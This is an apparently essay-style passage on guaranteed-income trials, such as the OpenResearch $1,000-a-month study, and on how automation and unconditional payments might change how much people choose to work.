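Guaranteed-income trials test the same thing with people who have little money and haven't chosen to gamble. In a trial run by the research organisation OpenResearch, two non-profits gave 1,000 people in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions. Another 2,000 people, chosen at random from the same pool, got $50 a month. All were aged 21 to 40. Their average household income was about $29,900 in 2019, so the larger payment raised it by about 40 per cent.

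Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, compared the two groups using surveys, state employment records and participants' phone diaries. The people who got $1,000 were 3.9 percentage points less likely to be working or looking for work. They worked one to two fewer hours a week, and their partners cut back by about as much. Not counting the payments, their individual incomes were about $1,800 a year lower than the other group's, and their households earned 29 cents less for every dollar they received.

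Recipients spent most of the time they gained on leisure. Vivalt and colleagues could rule out even small increases in the time spent on childcare, exercise or looking for a job. Recipients showed more interest in starting a business, but there was no clear increase in the number who did. They didn't move to better jobs, even though they could afford to search for longer. They also bought more of almost everything, particularly everyday goods and services. These households had plenty of unmet wants, but still used part of the money to work less.

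Other American pilots gave mixed results. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, reviews 30 randomised pilots that reported on employment. On average, the payments raised the share of people in work by 0.8 percentage points. But in the four pilots that paid at least 500 people, which together included more than half of all recipients, the share fell by 3.2 points. The larger trials deserve more weight, since most of the others were small and lost track of many participants.

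### When everyone gets richer at once

The four large pilots imply that a 1 per cent rise in income reduces employment by about 0.18 per cent. If the same relationship held for a tenfold rise, employment would fall by about a third. Nobody has tested a change of that size, and the experiments differ from a world of cheap necessities in other important ways.

A lottery winner who worked partly to keep up with her neighbours no longer has that reason to work. She still would if everyone got richer, so lotteries may exaggerate how much people would cut back. But a winner who takes Tuesdays off will find her friends at work and her employer unused to four-day contracts. If most people wanted Tuesdays off, firms would adapt and her friends would be free too, so she might take more free time than winners do now.

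Participants also knew that the trial would end after three years. Anyone who quit a job in the second year would soon need another, and a permanent income would remove that reason to keep working.

Most importantly, prizes and monthly payments do not change what an hour's work will buy, whereas automation might raise or lower it. If wages hold up while prices fall, an hour's work buys more, and the substitution effect offsets part of the income effect. If wages fall and people live partly on dividends, an hour's work buys less.

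Suppose automation halves the woman's wage to £10 an hour, and a national fund pays her £400 a week. If she keeps working 40 hours, she still has £800 a week, and her last pound is still worth one point. But an hour's pay is now worth only 10 points to her, while an hour off is worth 20. She will cut her hours, although she is no richer and her wants are no closer to being satisfied. Falling hours in an automated economy would therefore not show that people had run out of things to want. If many people cut back, employers who still need humans, such as care homes, would have to pay more, and some people would return to work.

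### Wanting a job as well as the pay

People also want jobs for company, status and routine. In the early 1930s the social psychologist Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village where almost everyone had depended on a textile factory that had closed. The villagers had far more free time than before, but they borrowed fewer library books, and many of the men spent their days aimlessly. Jahoda later argued that a job provides regular activity, contact with people outside the family, a shared purpose and a place in society, as well as a wage. But the villagers were also very poor, so the study can't separate the effects of losing their jobs from the effects of losing their pay.

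The evidence from people who receive money is suggestive but thin. In the OpenResearch trial, people who got $1,000 a month reported greater well-being in the first year, but by the second they were no happier than the comparison group, despite having more money and leisure. Further work on the trial, summarised in *New Research*, found some evidence that the payments led people to see work as more important for individuals and society. But $12,000 a year is not enough to live on, so most participants needed a job anyway. Lottery records have the same weakness, because tax returns don't show whether winners who keep working want the salary or their colleagues' company.

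People who like working could compete better with machines, because they would accept less pay. An AI system might write letters so cheaply that a clerk's work is worth only 80p an hour to a firm. She might accept that wage if a dividend covered her bills and she enjoyed the office. But if her desk and heating cost the firm £1 an hour, it would lose money even if she worked for nothing.

People already pay to sing in choirs and grow vegetables they could buy more cheaply, and hobbies like these can provide company and a reason to get up. It is harder to buy the feeling that other people depend on one's work. The clerk might pay the firm 20p an hour to keep her desk, but she would know that the firm didn't need her letters.
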